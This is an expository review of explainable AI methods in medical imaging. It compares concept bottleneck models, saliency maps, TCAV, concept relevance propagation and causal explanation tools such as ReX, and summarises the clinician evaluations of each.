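Lin and colleagues designed their progressive concept bottleneck model so that its concepts would depend on the relevant anatomy. It works in three stages:

1. A segmentation network outlines up to 14 regions, such as the thalamus, the stomach bubble and the background. The model then multiplies the original image by each outline, which leaves a cut-out of the region with its texture intact.
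2. A second network uses the cut-outs to score 27 properties taken from the ISUOG criteria. Some are grades from 0 to 10, such as how clearly the thalamus is visible. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the femur lies at less than 45 degrees to the horizontal.
3. A third network uses the properties to decide which part of the body the image shows and whether it is a standard plane.

The researchers trained each stage separately on an expert's labels to prevent leakage. To test whether each visibility score depended on the organ it was named after, they painted over the organ with the surrounding texture. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, should then have fallen to zero. For the cavum septi pellucidi it fell to 0.06, compared with 0.24 in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. For the umbilical vein, the scores were 0.02 and 0.15, respectively. Both models failed on the stomach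 bubble, with scores of 0.54 and 0.68 after it was painted over. A clinician who read "stomach visible" would have been misled, though the outline might have revealed the mistake.

The concepts did not make the model less accurate. On 2,666 images in eight categories, it was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for an equivalent model without concepts and 86.7% for the ordinary concept model. When every category counted equally, however rare, the figures were 66.5%, 58.8% and 59.2%, respectively. A version with outlines but no named properties had the best overall accuracy, 89.9%, but only 63.1% when categories counted equally.

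A user can correct the progressive model by redrawing an outline or changing a property. In one example, the model missed the cerebellum, which should be out of view in a standard head plane. Adding the outline raised the cerebellum's visibility score from 0.02 to 0.92 and corrected the final answer. Across all the images, simulated corrections to the outlines raised accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.0%, since most outlines were already good. Clinicians in pilot tests valued the outlines for making quick decisions, but Lin and colleagues judged the properties far easier to correct.

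This requires a lot of labelling, because a specialist has to outline the fetal structures in each training image and grade their properties. Some chest X-ray concepts require less expertise to label. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that a non-expert can recognise a fracture or a support device, while other findings need a radiologist.

Koh and colleagues reply that labels can partly offset the work of adding them by reducing the number of images needed. Their sequential concept model, trained on about a quarter of the knee X-rays, performed as well as the standard model trained on all of them. They add that labeling may take little extra work when a doctor has to look at the images anyway. This argument is more convincing for a short list of findings than for hand-drawn outlines. Lin and colleagues suggest that attention maps or eye-tracking could replace the outlines,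 but attention maps would be risky because they poorly matched the patches that mattered in the chest X-ray tests.

A fixed list of concepts can also omit something important. This risk is unusually low for standard planes, because the ISUOG criteria define a correct plane and a model can cover them all, whereas no such list exists for pneumonia. Even in fetal ultrasound, the criteria cover only image quality, so a model could correctly report that every landmark is clearly visible in a fetus with a serious heart defect.

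Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel, a direct path from the image to the answer, to make up for missing concepts. But the side channel may carry information about the listed concepts too, so correcting one of them may not have its full effect on the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels as a direct route for leakage. A side channel might make the model more accurate, but the listed concepts would no longer fully explain its answer.

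### The Danish fetal growth study

Few researchers have tested the explanations that ultrasound models produce. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 of 387 core studies reported any evaluation beyond presenting the explanation. A Danish team evaluated a modified version of the progressive model much more thoroughly. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the model's answers, the correctness of its explanations and their usefulness to clinicians.

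The team developed the model with 9,352 images from 17 Danish hospitals. Of these, 3,342 had manual labels and showed the head, abdomen or femur. The other 6,010 were background images from second-trimester scans, showing structures such as the spine or placenta, and were used to train the model to ignore such views. The team then recorded videos of new scans of 122 pregnant women at two hospitals and used 100 of the videos for the evaluation. Experts (fetal medicine specialists and sonographers) performed 78 of these scans, and obstetricians or trainees performed the other 22.

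The model's overall accuracy was 96.3%, but the background images, which it classified perfectly, inflate that figure. When the model classified a femur image as a standard plane, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the abdomen and 57% for the head.

The model also chose the best frame for each body part in each video, and 36 expert clinicians compared its choices with the operators' own images without knowing which was which. On average, the experts rated the two as equal 52.6% of the time, preferred the operator's image 24.5% of the time and the model's 22.8%. The operators' femur images met the ISUOG criteria more often than the model's (63% against 55%), while the differences for the head and abdomen were not significant.

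Two experts examined 120 images of low, medium and high quality to judge whether the explanations were correct. Bashir and colleagues report that the experts agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the concept explanations in 74.2%. Because the experts did not agree with about a quarter of the concept explanations, it matters more that clinicians can check and correct the concepts, and a clinician who accepts them unchecked will often accept a mistake.

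Finally, 46 clinicians from six hospitals judged whether the explanations were useful. Each reviewed 12 images, four per body part, shown with both the outlines and the concept explanations.

| Clinicians | Outlines judged useful | Concept explanations judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (14) | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| Obstetricians (18) | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Trainees (14) | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All (46) | 72.4% | 75.0% |

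The totals are 399 of 551 votes for the outlines (72.4%) and 412 of 549 for the concept explanations (75%). The article's discussion gives 74.5% and 74.3% instead, but the vote counts support the figures in the table. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), also quotes 72.4% and 75%. The 75% is the rating for the concept explanations, not an overall score.

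The gap between the two totals is too small to show that clinicians preferred named concepts to outlines. Experts rated concepts useful more often than outlines, by 11 percentage points, while trainees slightly favoured outlines. Bashir and colleagues write that obstetricians were more likely than the other groups to find both kinds of explanation useful, but in their table, experts found concepts useful more often than obstetricians did.

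The low ratings from trainees are surprising, since the Australian intensive care staff expected explanations to help junior colleagues most. Perhaps an explanation such as "cavum septi pellucidi not visible" is of limited use to someone who doesn't yet know how to find that structure. Bashir and colleagues caution that the people who rate feedback as useful are not necessarily the ones who benefit from it.

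Nobody in the study saw a saliency map, so the 75% rating for concepts is not evidence that clinicians prefer concepts to saliency maps. Bashir and colleagues mention Grad-CAM only in the discussion, where they argue that heatmaps can lack precision and that many clinicians don't have the technical expertise to interpret them. The study also had no group that received the model's answers without explanations, which would have shown what the explanations added.

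The 46 clinicians volunteered to do the ratings, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. They tended to find the explanations less useful when the image was poor, which is when an operator most needs to know what is wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as low and count it as one of only four among their 51 studies that tested explanations in a prospective clinical setting. The scans were recorded prospectively, but the clinicians rated still images afterwards and did not use the explanations while scanning. They also could not correct a concept, so the study did not test the main practical advantage of a concept bottleneck model.

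Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether the model improved anyone's scans, but there is some reason to think that feedback on image quality could. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an AI quality-control system in 34 Chinese hospitals, where the share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. That evaluation did not test explanations, so it does not show whether naming the missing landmark helps.

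### Using the concepts during a scan

The trial by Wong and colleagues comes closer to showing how clinicians would use the concepts in practice, although it involved only eight users and two patients. Six were medical students, of whom two saw the full explanations, two saw only whether they had reached or were close to a standard plane, and two had no help from the model.

Of the two students with full explanations, one found it helpful to know which landmarks were visible and the other was neutral. Two of the students without full explanations found it hard to work out what was missing from an image. A concept explanation provides that information, but it did not show students how to get a better image. All four students with some form of AI help moved the probe blindly until the display indicated a standard plane, and three wanted to be told which way to move it.

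An obstetrician used the model differently, taking screenshots during the scan and then going through the explanations to choose the best images for the report. This kind of checking would be expected if the argument for concepts is right, and the obstetrician already knew the anatomy and had time to look.

Clinicians can easily compare a named finding with the image, but they may not always do so carefully, and a named finding can make a wrong prediction seem well reasoned. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which concept scores and example-based explanations raised confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

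## Specialists compare saliency maps with concept explanations in MRI, endoscopy and chest X-ray

The clinicians in the Danish fetal growth study never saw a saliency map. In other fields, small groups of specialists have judged saliency maps, concept explanations or both. Prostate MRI seems well suited to comparing the two, because radiologists have tried both on related prostate MRI tasks.

### Prostate MRI

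In their 2026 review, Ud Din and colleagues compare three papers on prostate imaging. In two of them, ten radiologists received attribution maps. According to the review, the radiologists in one paper rated the maps poorly on every dimension, and those in the other detected lesions no better with them. In the third paper, seven radiologists used interactive concept explanations, with positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one.

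The papers don't support a clear-cut contrast between saliency maps and concept explanations. *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024) reports the supposedly poor ratings of saliency maps. Ten radiologists, with 12 years' experience on average, each looked at 25 MRI images and decided whether a lesion was present. Five images had no saliency map. The other 20 each had a map from one of five attribution methods, so each radiologist saw only four maps per method.

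Whether a saliency map helped depended on the method used to produce it. Radiologists detected lesions better with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, and with SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for an answer among parts of the image. They did worse with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average usefulness ratings were lukewarm, ranging from 2.0 for SHAP to 3.8 for BayLIME, which also displays how uncertain its map is. Seven of the nine methods that Gulum and colleagues report on scored above the midpoint of 3. SHAP helped but received the lowest rating, below the 2.85 given to SmoothGrad, which did harm. With so few images per method, these could be chance results, but they are a reason not to rely on ratings to judge whether a method helps.

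The review includes a fourth prostate paper but leaves it out of this comparison. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, Trombley, Gulum and colleagues (2022) also tested ten radiologists, mainly with maps that display their own uncertainty. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported lesions that were real with the share of real lesions they found. The score was 58.8 without a map, 63.9 with a map and 66.8 with a map that showed its uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last figures overlap slightly (46.2 to 64.3 and 62.2 to 74.4). The radiologists also saw different images with and without maps, so part of the gain may come from easier images.

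These papers are probably not independent, and may report only one or two experiments. The 2022 and 2024 papers print the same table of ratings, including the confidence intervals, for the four methods that display uncertainty. All twelve averages in that table are multiples of one-seventh (3.14 is 22/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), which suggests that the ratings came from seven radiologists rather than ten. The paper that found no improvement in detection, a 2022 conference paper by Gulum and colleagues, tested the same five attribution methods as the 2024 paper.

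Another problem with the ratings is that Trombley and colleagues asked the radiologists whether each map helped them understand why the model had given its answer, but hid that answer to avoid influencing them. The radiologists therefore seem to have rated the maps mainly as pointers to a lesion, and their comments fit this reading. They liked maps that drew their attention to a small lesion they had missed, and they wanted the highlighted area to match the one they would have marked themselves. They disliked noisy maps and complained that the maps often highlighted prostatitis (inflammation of the prostate) instead of the lesion.

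The concept explanations in the review's comparison came from *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023). The model explains its classification using features from PI-RADS, the standard system for scoring how suspicious a prostate lesion looks on MRI. Tobias Penzkofer, one of the researchers, said in Diagnostic Imaging that these explanations could help with ambiguous cases and expose the model's obvious misclassifications.

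This evidence doesn't justify ranking concept explanations above saliency maps. The radiologists with saliency maps judged whether a single type of MRI image, cropped around the prostate, contained a lesion, while those with concept explanations assigned PI-RADS scores and could interact with the explanations. An explanation in PI-RADS terms also gives radiologists some of the information used to assign the score, so it could improve scoring without giving any insight into the model. The review's table of methods lists both Grad-CAM and a concept method for the study by Hamm and colleagues, so heatmaps may have contributed to the result. One study had seven readers and another had ten, so two or three unusually sceptical radiologists could account for much of the difference in ratings.

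### Muscle MRI and the localisation problem

The complaint that maps highlight the wrong area came up again when seven radiologists evaluated an AI model for distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle disorders. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) had tried to build better saliency maps into the model. One part of their network processes the whole image and another processes small patches. An "attention gate" then selects local details based on the overall context, and the resulting map shows the areas it emphasised.

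The model itself was very accurate. On 1,371 MRI images, it classified 94.8% correctly as healthy or affected. To check the maps, the researchers compared them with outlines of the diseased muscle that a senior radiologist had drawn. They used two measures:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{k \in GT} R_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k}, \qquad \mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top-}K} \cap GT|}{|GT|}$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance the map assigns to pixel *k*, *N* is the number of pixels in the image and $GT$ is the set of pixels inside the radiologist's outline. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy (RRA) is the share of the map's *K* most relevant pixels that fall inside the outline, where *K* is the number of pixels the outline contains.

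Suppose a diseased muscle covers 500 pixels. If 30% of the map's relevance lies on that muscle, RMA is 0.30. If 200 of the map's 500 most relevant pixels lie there, RRA is 0.40. A perfect map would score 1 on both. The scores depend on the size of the muscle, because a map that spread its relevance evenly over the image would score 0.10 if the muscle filled a tenth of the image.

The attention-gate maps had the highest overlap of the versions the researchers tried, but it was still low. Only five muscle images had outlines, so the researchers repeated the test on a public collection of breast ultrasound images in which every lesion is outlined, and overlap was low there too. The radiologists also found that the maps were not anatomically specific enough and had limited clinical value. All seven had used AI tools before and rated their understanding of AI as fairly high, so unfamiliarity with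 AI probably doesn't explain their criticism.

A saliency map can overlap little with the diseased muscle and still be faithful, because the model may have used something else. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues therefore warn against judging explanations by overlap alone. A clinician who sees colour on a healthy muscle can't tell whether the map or the model is at fault.

A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta had already measured the localisation problem on a larger scale in chest X-rays. Their benchmark, CheXlocalize, published in 2022, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. The Decoder reported that every method located the abnormalities less well than the radiologists did, and that the team considered the methods not ready for widespread clinical use. The prostate radiologists' comments suggest that this is a reasonable test of how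 clinicians use saliency maps, though it is a little unfair to the maps, because they were meant to show what influenced a model while the radiologists were trying to locate the disease.

Newer studies still find this problem. The muscle MRI maps came three years after CheXlocalize, from an architecture designed for better localisation. Also in 2025, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan tested Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME on 921 chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities (*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*). LIME covers different parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. All three methods often missed the boxes, and they differed in which pixels they marked as most important, even though they were explaining the same model.

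A more basic worry is that a saliency map may depend very little on what the model has learned. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned about pneumonia, so a map that explains the model's output should look completely different. With some saliency methods, the map barely changes and looks just as convincing. Such a map must depend mostly on the image itself, for example by tracing the edges of the ribs and heart.

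*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* made this test one of four requirements for a trustworthy map. The others are that the map locates the abnormality, is repeatable and is reproducible. The study tested eight common saliency methods against these requirements on two large public radiology datasets. A clinician looking at a map can judge only whether it locates the abnormality, and only if they already know where the abnormality is.

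### How TCAV and concept relevance propagation find concepts

Concept explanations are supposed to solve part of this problem by naming what the model responded to. A concept bottleneck model has concepts built in, but a hospital may want to explain a model that doesn't. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tried two methods for explaining such a model and showed gastroenterologists the results alongside Grad-CAM saliency maps. Their model classified images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal, and was right on 95.3% of the test images and 88 of 100 images from other datasets.

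In the first method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), researchers define a concept by choosing examples. For "polyp", they collect images with and without polyps, run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction from "no polyp" to "polyp".

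TCAV then asks whether moving an image's activations slightly in that direction would raise the model's score for a class:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for image *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, the polyp vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient of the "abnormal" score for one image is (0.5, −0.2). Then $S$ = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, which is positive. If 45 of 50 abnormal images have a positive $S$, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score ignores the size of $S$, so an image with an $S$ of 0.001 counts as much as this one. A high TCAV score means that the concept raises the "abnormal" score on most images, but the effect may be tiny.

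Storás and colleagues tested two concepts, polyps and medical instruments, with 20 pairs of example sets for each. Repeating the test shows whether the score depends on the choice of examples. For polyps, the TCAV score was 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, as expected, since every abnormal image in that test set contained a polyp. For instruments, the result was not statistically significant, which also seemed right because doctors use instruments in both healthy and diseased patients.

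Concept relevance propagation (CRP) takes its concepts from the network instead of from examples, and assumes that each channel in a layer has learned one concept. It works backwards from the model's output, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it. It can draw a heatmap for one channel by following only the share that passed through that channel. The clinician gets one heatmap for "polyp" and another for "instrument", each with a number for how much the concept contributed to the answer.

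The label on a CRP heatmap is partly the researchers' interpretation, because someone still has to work out what each channel stands for. The layer that Storås and colleagues examined has 2,048 channels, so they used the TCAV vectors to find the most promising ones and inspected between 9 and 12 for each combination of concept and class. The channels they labelled "polyp" and "instrument" differed between normal and abnormal images.

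The two methods disagreed about instruments. The CRP heatmaps suggested that the model treated an instrument as a sign that the image was normal, which makes no medical sense. To test this, the researchers cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. A pasted instrument might hide part of a polyp, which would explain some of the fall but not the rise on normal images. The results confirmed that the model was using instruments as a shortcut, which TCAV had missed.

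This result counts against the hope that named concepts will be easier to trust than heatmaps. A gastroenterologist who saw only the TCAV plot would have concluded that instruments did not matter. Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV can fail when the linear classifier estimates the concept's direction badly. CRP, in turn, works only if the network stores a concept in a single channel. Storås and colleagues recommend using such methods together, which is sensible for developers but gives busy clinicians more to read.

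### Five gastroenterologists, five preferences

Storås and colleagues sent their explanations and nine questions to five gastroenterologists, all experienced endoscopists who knew something about machine learning. The doctors saw explanations from Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV, plus two displays built on CRP that group similar predictions around typical images, or prototypes. One display is a map of the groups. The other, a prototype-concept matrix, is a grid of numbers that shows how relevant each concept is to each prototype.

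| Gastroenterologist | Grad-CAM | CRP heatmaps | TCAV scores | Prototype displays | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive | Grad-CAM |
| 2 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive | Prototype-concept matrices |
| 3 | Mixed | Positive | Negative | Negative | Grad-CAM or CRP, depending on use |
| 4 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive for model development | None |
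| 5 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together |

The first gastroenterologist chose Grad-CAM because it was easy to interpret. The second wanted concepts from CRP, each shown with the images that best represented it. The third preferred Grad-CAM for detecting an abnormality and CRP for characterising it. This makes sense, because a doctor looking for a polyp needs to know where it is, and after finding it needs to know what kind it is.

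The fourth did not want explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists. The fifth wanted Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together because each gave a different insight into the model. Most of the group disagreed and preferred a single explanation, to keep the information simple.

Three of the five specialists included Grad-CAM in their choice, and three included some form of concept explanation. The second gastroenterologist was the only one to choose concepts over Grad-CAM, and the first was the only one to prefer Grad-CAM. CRP heatmaps, the most direct alternative to an ordinary saliency map, received three negative assessments and two positive ones.

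Storås and colleagues report that these gastroenterologists' preferences varied, and they conclude that none of the explanations was ready for clinical use. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues wrongly write that the gastroenterologists explicitly preferred concept-based to gradient-based explanations for clinical relevance. The review cites only this study and the prostate study by Hamm and colleagues for its statement that clinicians prefer concepts to gradient-based methods. Without the gastroenterologists, the only evidence it cites for that statement comes from seven radiologists.

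One doctor found heatmaps useful for checking whether the model had used the same area of the image as the clinician. Another pointed out that a model doesn't necessarily interpret an image as a doctor does, so an unexpected heatmap could reduce the doctor's trust even when the model's answer is correct. The prostate radiologists, who wanted maps to match their own reading, might well have reacted this way. Concept explanations can cause the same problem, since a model can give a correct diagnosis but name a finding the doctor doesn't see.

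The concept displays seem to have been most useful for finding faults in the model. In the prototype map, polyps that doctors had stained with blue dye formed a group far from other polyps. One gastroenterologist noted that software often mistakes a single polyp for several when its appearance changes during a procedure, and judging by the map, this model might do the same. The prototypes for normal images showed that the model had learned to recognise the small green inset showing the endoscope's position. Developers can act on these findings by changing the training data, but a doctor can't do that during a colonoscopy.

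The study's design may have made the concept explanations look worse than they are. The doctors saw them in a questionnaire rather than during an endoscopy, and several found the example images too small to examine. Storås and colleagues also tested only two concepts, neither of which describes a polyp in any detail. Concepts for a polyp's surface structure would be more useful for characterising it. One suggestion was to show several concepts in a single heatmap, each in a different colour, so that doctors would not have to compare separate heatmaps.

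An overlapping group of researchers had earlier compared saliency methods with each other. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2024), Hicks, Storås and colleagues asked doctors to assess "intrinsic" explanations, which draw on the inner workings of the network, and "extrinsic" ones, which treat it as a closed box. Grad-CAM is intrinsic because it uses the network's feature maps and gradients. The doctors preferred its heatmaps to those from SHAP. The prostate radiologists also rated SHAP the least useful, so doctors who say they dislike saliency maps may be objecting to a particular method. Comparing concept explanations with SHAP alone would therefore give the concept explanations an advantage.

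### Lung cancer concepts chosen with a radiologist

Concept explanations did best in the chest X-ray study by Rafferty and colleagues (2025). Their concept bottleneck model, XpertXAI, detects lung cancer and four other conditions. A consultant radiologist listed its 17 concepts in about 20 minutes. Five relate to lung cancer, including "mass", "nodule" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung).

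This approach avoids most of the labelling that made the fetal ultrasound model expensive. Each X-ray in the dataset already had a radiology report. Software searched the reports for the radiologist's phrases, ignored negative mentions such as "no nodule", and marked each concept as present or absent. A decision tree gives the final answer, and the clinician sees the two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation.

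A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP mostly scored 0. The radiologist noted that they often highlighted clear areas of lung or areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 for every healthy X-ray and for most of those with cancer. The only criticism was that the model sometimes confused masses and nodules.

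For one X-ray with a mass at the hilum, Grad-CAM and LIME scored 0 and SHAP scored 1. XpertXAI gave "mass" and "irregular hilum", which is close to what a radiologist would write in the report.

The gap is large, but the comparison favoured XpertXAI in several ways. The saliency maps explained a different model, a standard network that was worse at identifying the conditions (F1 score of 0.740, compared with 0.866 for XpertXAI). Some maps may have looked irrelevant because they correctly showed that the weaker model relied on the wrong parts of the image.

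The comparison was particularly unequal for the healthy X-rays, which made up a third of the test images. XpertXAI has a concept called "unremarkable", which is a good explanation for a healthy scan. A saliency map cannot show that nothing is wrong, because it has to colour some part of the image, and any coloured area on a healthy X-ray will look irrelevant. It was therefore almost impossible for the maps to score well on these images.

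The scores also came from a single radiologist, and the paper's wording suggests that the same person chose the concepts. If so, XpertXAI's high scores partly reflect the radiologist's agreement with their own vocabulary. Even an independent rater could not have been blind to the method, because a two-word explanation is easy to tell from a heatmap. Clinical relevance measures plausibility, so leakage in the concept scores would not have lowered the ratings.

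The same study also compared XpertXAI with XCBs, another concept model, which learns its concepts from radiology reports without an expert's help. This comparison is fairer than the one with saliency maps because both models explain their answers in words. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on X-rays with cancer, far above the saliency maps, but it tended to name abnormalities that weren't there, such as consolidation, and did worse on healthy scans. Across the full test set of 3,590 X-rays, XpertXAI identified the concepts in the original reports more accurately, with an F1 score of 0.842 compared with 0.799. The two models differ in other respects, so the radiologist's list may not explain the whole gap, but the list took only 20 minutes of a consultant's time, which is worth spending to get concepts that other radiologists would recognise.

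## How a causal explanation of an image classifier is made

When researchers pasted instruments into endoscopy images, the model became more likely to answer "normal". This was causal evidence about the model because the researchers changed one thing and the model's output changed. Three techniques use this kind of experiment to explain a model's output, though they don't explain the patient's disease. One masks parts of the image, another changes the model's internal values for a named finding, and the third alters the image until the model's answer changes.

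### A part of the image that is enough for the answer

The tool ReX (Causal Responsibility eXplanations) explains a classifier by covering parts of an image. It needs only the classifier's answers, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product with secret inner workings. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a set of pixels that is enough on its own for the classifier to give its original answer. No smaller part of the set can be enough. For the man with pneumonia, the explanation might be a patch of the right upper lobe on an otherwise blank image.

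Finding the exact set is impractical because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. ReX therefore looks for an approximate answer:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of masked and unmasked rectangles.
2. It scores each rectangle's responsibility for the answer, divides the important ones into four again and repeats the test, stopping when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels.
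3. It starts again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and averages the scores. A single division could cut the important area into pieces.
4. It adds pixels to a blank image, beginning with the highest scores, until the classifier gives its original answer.

The score in the second step is the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is only 1/6. The general formula is

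$$r = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before this vote becomes decisive. A vote that can never become decisive has a responsibility of 0. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply the formula to images. Here *k* counts the other parts of the image that someone would have to mask first, without changing the answer, before masking this part changed it.

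Suppose the man's X-ray has four regions, A to D, and the model outputs "pneumonia" whenever A is visible together with B or C. Region D does not affect the output.

| Region | When masking it changes the answer | *k* | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | 0 | 1 |
| B | Only after masking C | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | Only after masking B | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | Never | None | 0 |

In their later article, Chockler, Kelly and their co-authors instead define a region's responsibility as one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes ReX in the same way. In the example, the smallest sufficient sets are A with B and A with C, so A, B and C would all score 1/2, and the scores would no longer show that A is necessary. Readers of a responsibility map therefore need to know which definition it uses.

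An image can also contain several sufficient sets. In one photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate patches that were each enough for the model to answer "starfish". A ReX explanation therefore shows that a patch is enough for the model's answer, not that the model needed it. Kelly and colleagues also use a stricter "complete" explanation, which is enough on its own and changes the answer when it is removed from the image.

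Masking produces images unlike the X-rays a model learned from, such as a patch of lung on a blank background. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), the size of the sufficient set seems to indicate how well a model handles such unfamiliar images. A small sufficient set may therefore reflect how well the model handles blank backgrounds as well as how concentrated its evidence is.

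### ReX and Grad-CAM on brain MRI

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, compared ReX with Grad-CAM and three other tools on MRI scans from 110 patients with brain tumours. They used the 1,252 images in which the model had correctly detected a tumour, and compared each explanation with a radiologist's outline. Their main measure of overlap was the Dice coefficient:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

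Here *X* is the set of pixels in the explanation and *Y* the set inside the outline. If an explanation of 300 pixels shares 200 with an outline containing 500, the coefficient is 400/800, or 0.5. A second, "penalised" version also accounts for how far the explanation is from the tumour and how much their sizes differ.

| Average result | ReX | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient (1 is perfect) | 0.42 | 0.33 |
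| Penalised Dice coefficient (1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Separate areas in each explanation | 1.45 | 9.08 |

ReX did better on every measure, and fewer separate areas would give a clinician less to check. Blake and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's areas often lie close together, so the difference in number is less serious than it looks. However, some of ReX's explanations had straight edges that matched nothing in the anatomy.

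These results do not show that ReX's explanations were more causal. To make the tools comparable, the researchers took the highest-scoring pixels from each Grad-CAM map until those pixels alone were enough for the model to answer "tumour". Every explanation was therefore sufficient, and the scores measured how well each one agreed with a radiologist. Because this conversion closely resembles the last step of ReX, it may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The study also used only one dataset and one model, no clinicians rated the explanations, and some of the researchers had developed ReX.

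*3D ReX* (2025) extends the method from single images to whole scans, with a small test on a model that detects strokes.

### Whether a named finding carries the effect

A ReX patch shows where the evidence is but doesn't name it. TCAV, the method the gastroenterologists saw, names concepts, but a network can contain information about a concept without using it to reach an answer. To address this problem, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, it can estimate how much of a drug's effect on stroke risk comes from lowering blood pressure.

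The researchers took their concepts from a collection of 473,000 chest X-rays and 206,000 radiology reports. Software searched the reports for findings that radiologists often mention alongside a diagnosis, and recorded whether each report confirmed the finding, ruled it out or left it uncertain. One finding was a blunt costophrenic angle, in which the normally sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm looks rounded.

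They then looked for each finding inside a network they had already trained to diagnose X-rays. A logistic regression predicted the finding from the network's hidden units, with a penalty that reduced most of the weights to zero. The few units with nonzero weights became the "concept units" for that finding. At this stage, the units were only correlated with the finding.

To test whether those units affected the diagnosis, the researchers used a generative network to alter each X-ray until the diagnosis flipped. They then mixed the internal values from the original image *x* and the altered image *x′*:

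$$\mathrm{Direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi(V(x),\, \bar V(x'))}{f(x)} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi(V(x'),\, \bar V(x))}{f(x)} - 1\right]$$

Here $V$ is the values of the concept units, $\bar V$ is the values of the other units in the same layer, and $\Phi$ is the rest of the network, which turns these values into a diagnosis. $f(x)$ is the model's output for the original X-ray, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images. The indirect effect is the average change in output when only the concept units take their values from the altered image. For the direct effect, the concept units keep their original values and everything else comes from the altered image.

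Suppose the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.80 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and an altered version of it a probability of 0.08. The total effect is 0.08/0.80 − 1 = −0.90. If changing only the units for "blunt costophrenic angle" lowers the probability to 0.32, the indirect effect is −0.60. If changing all the other units lowers it to 0.60, the direct effect is −0.25. The blunt angle therefore accounts for most of the effect. The two parts don't add up exactly to the total because the units can interact.

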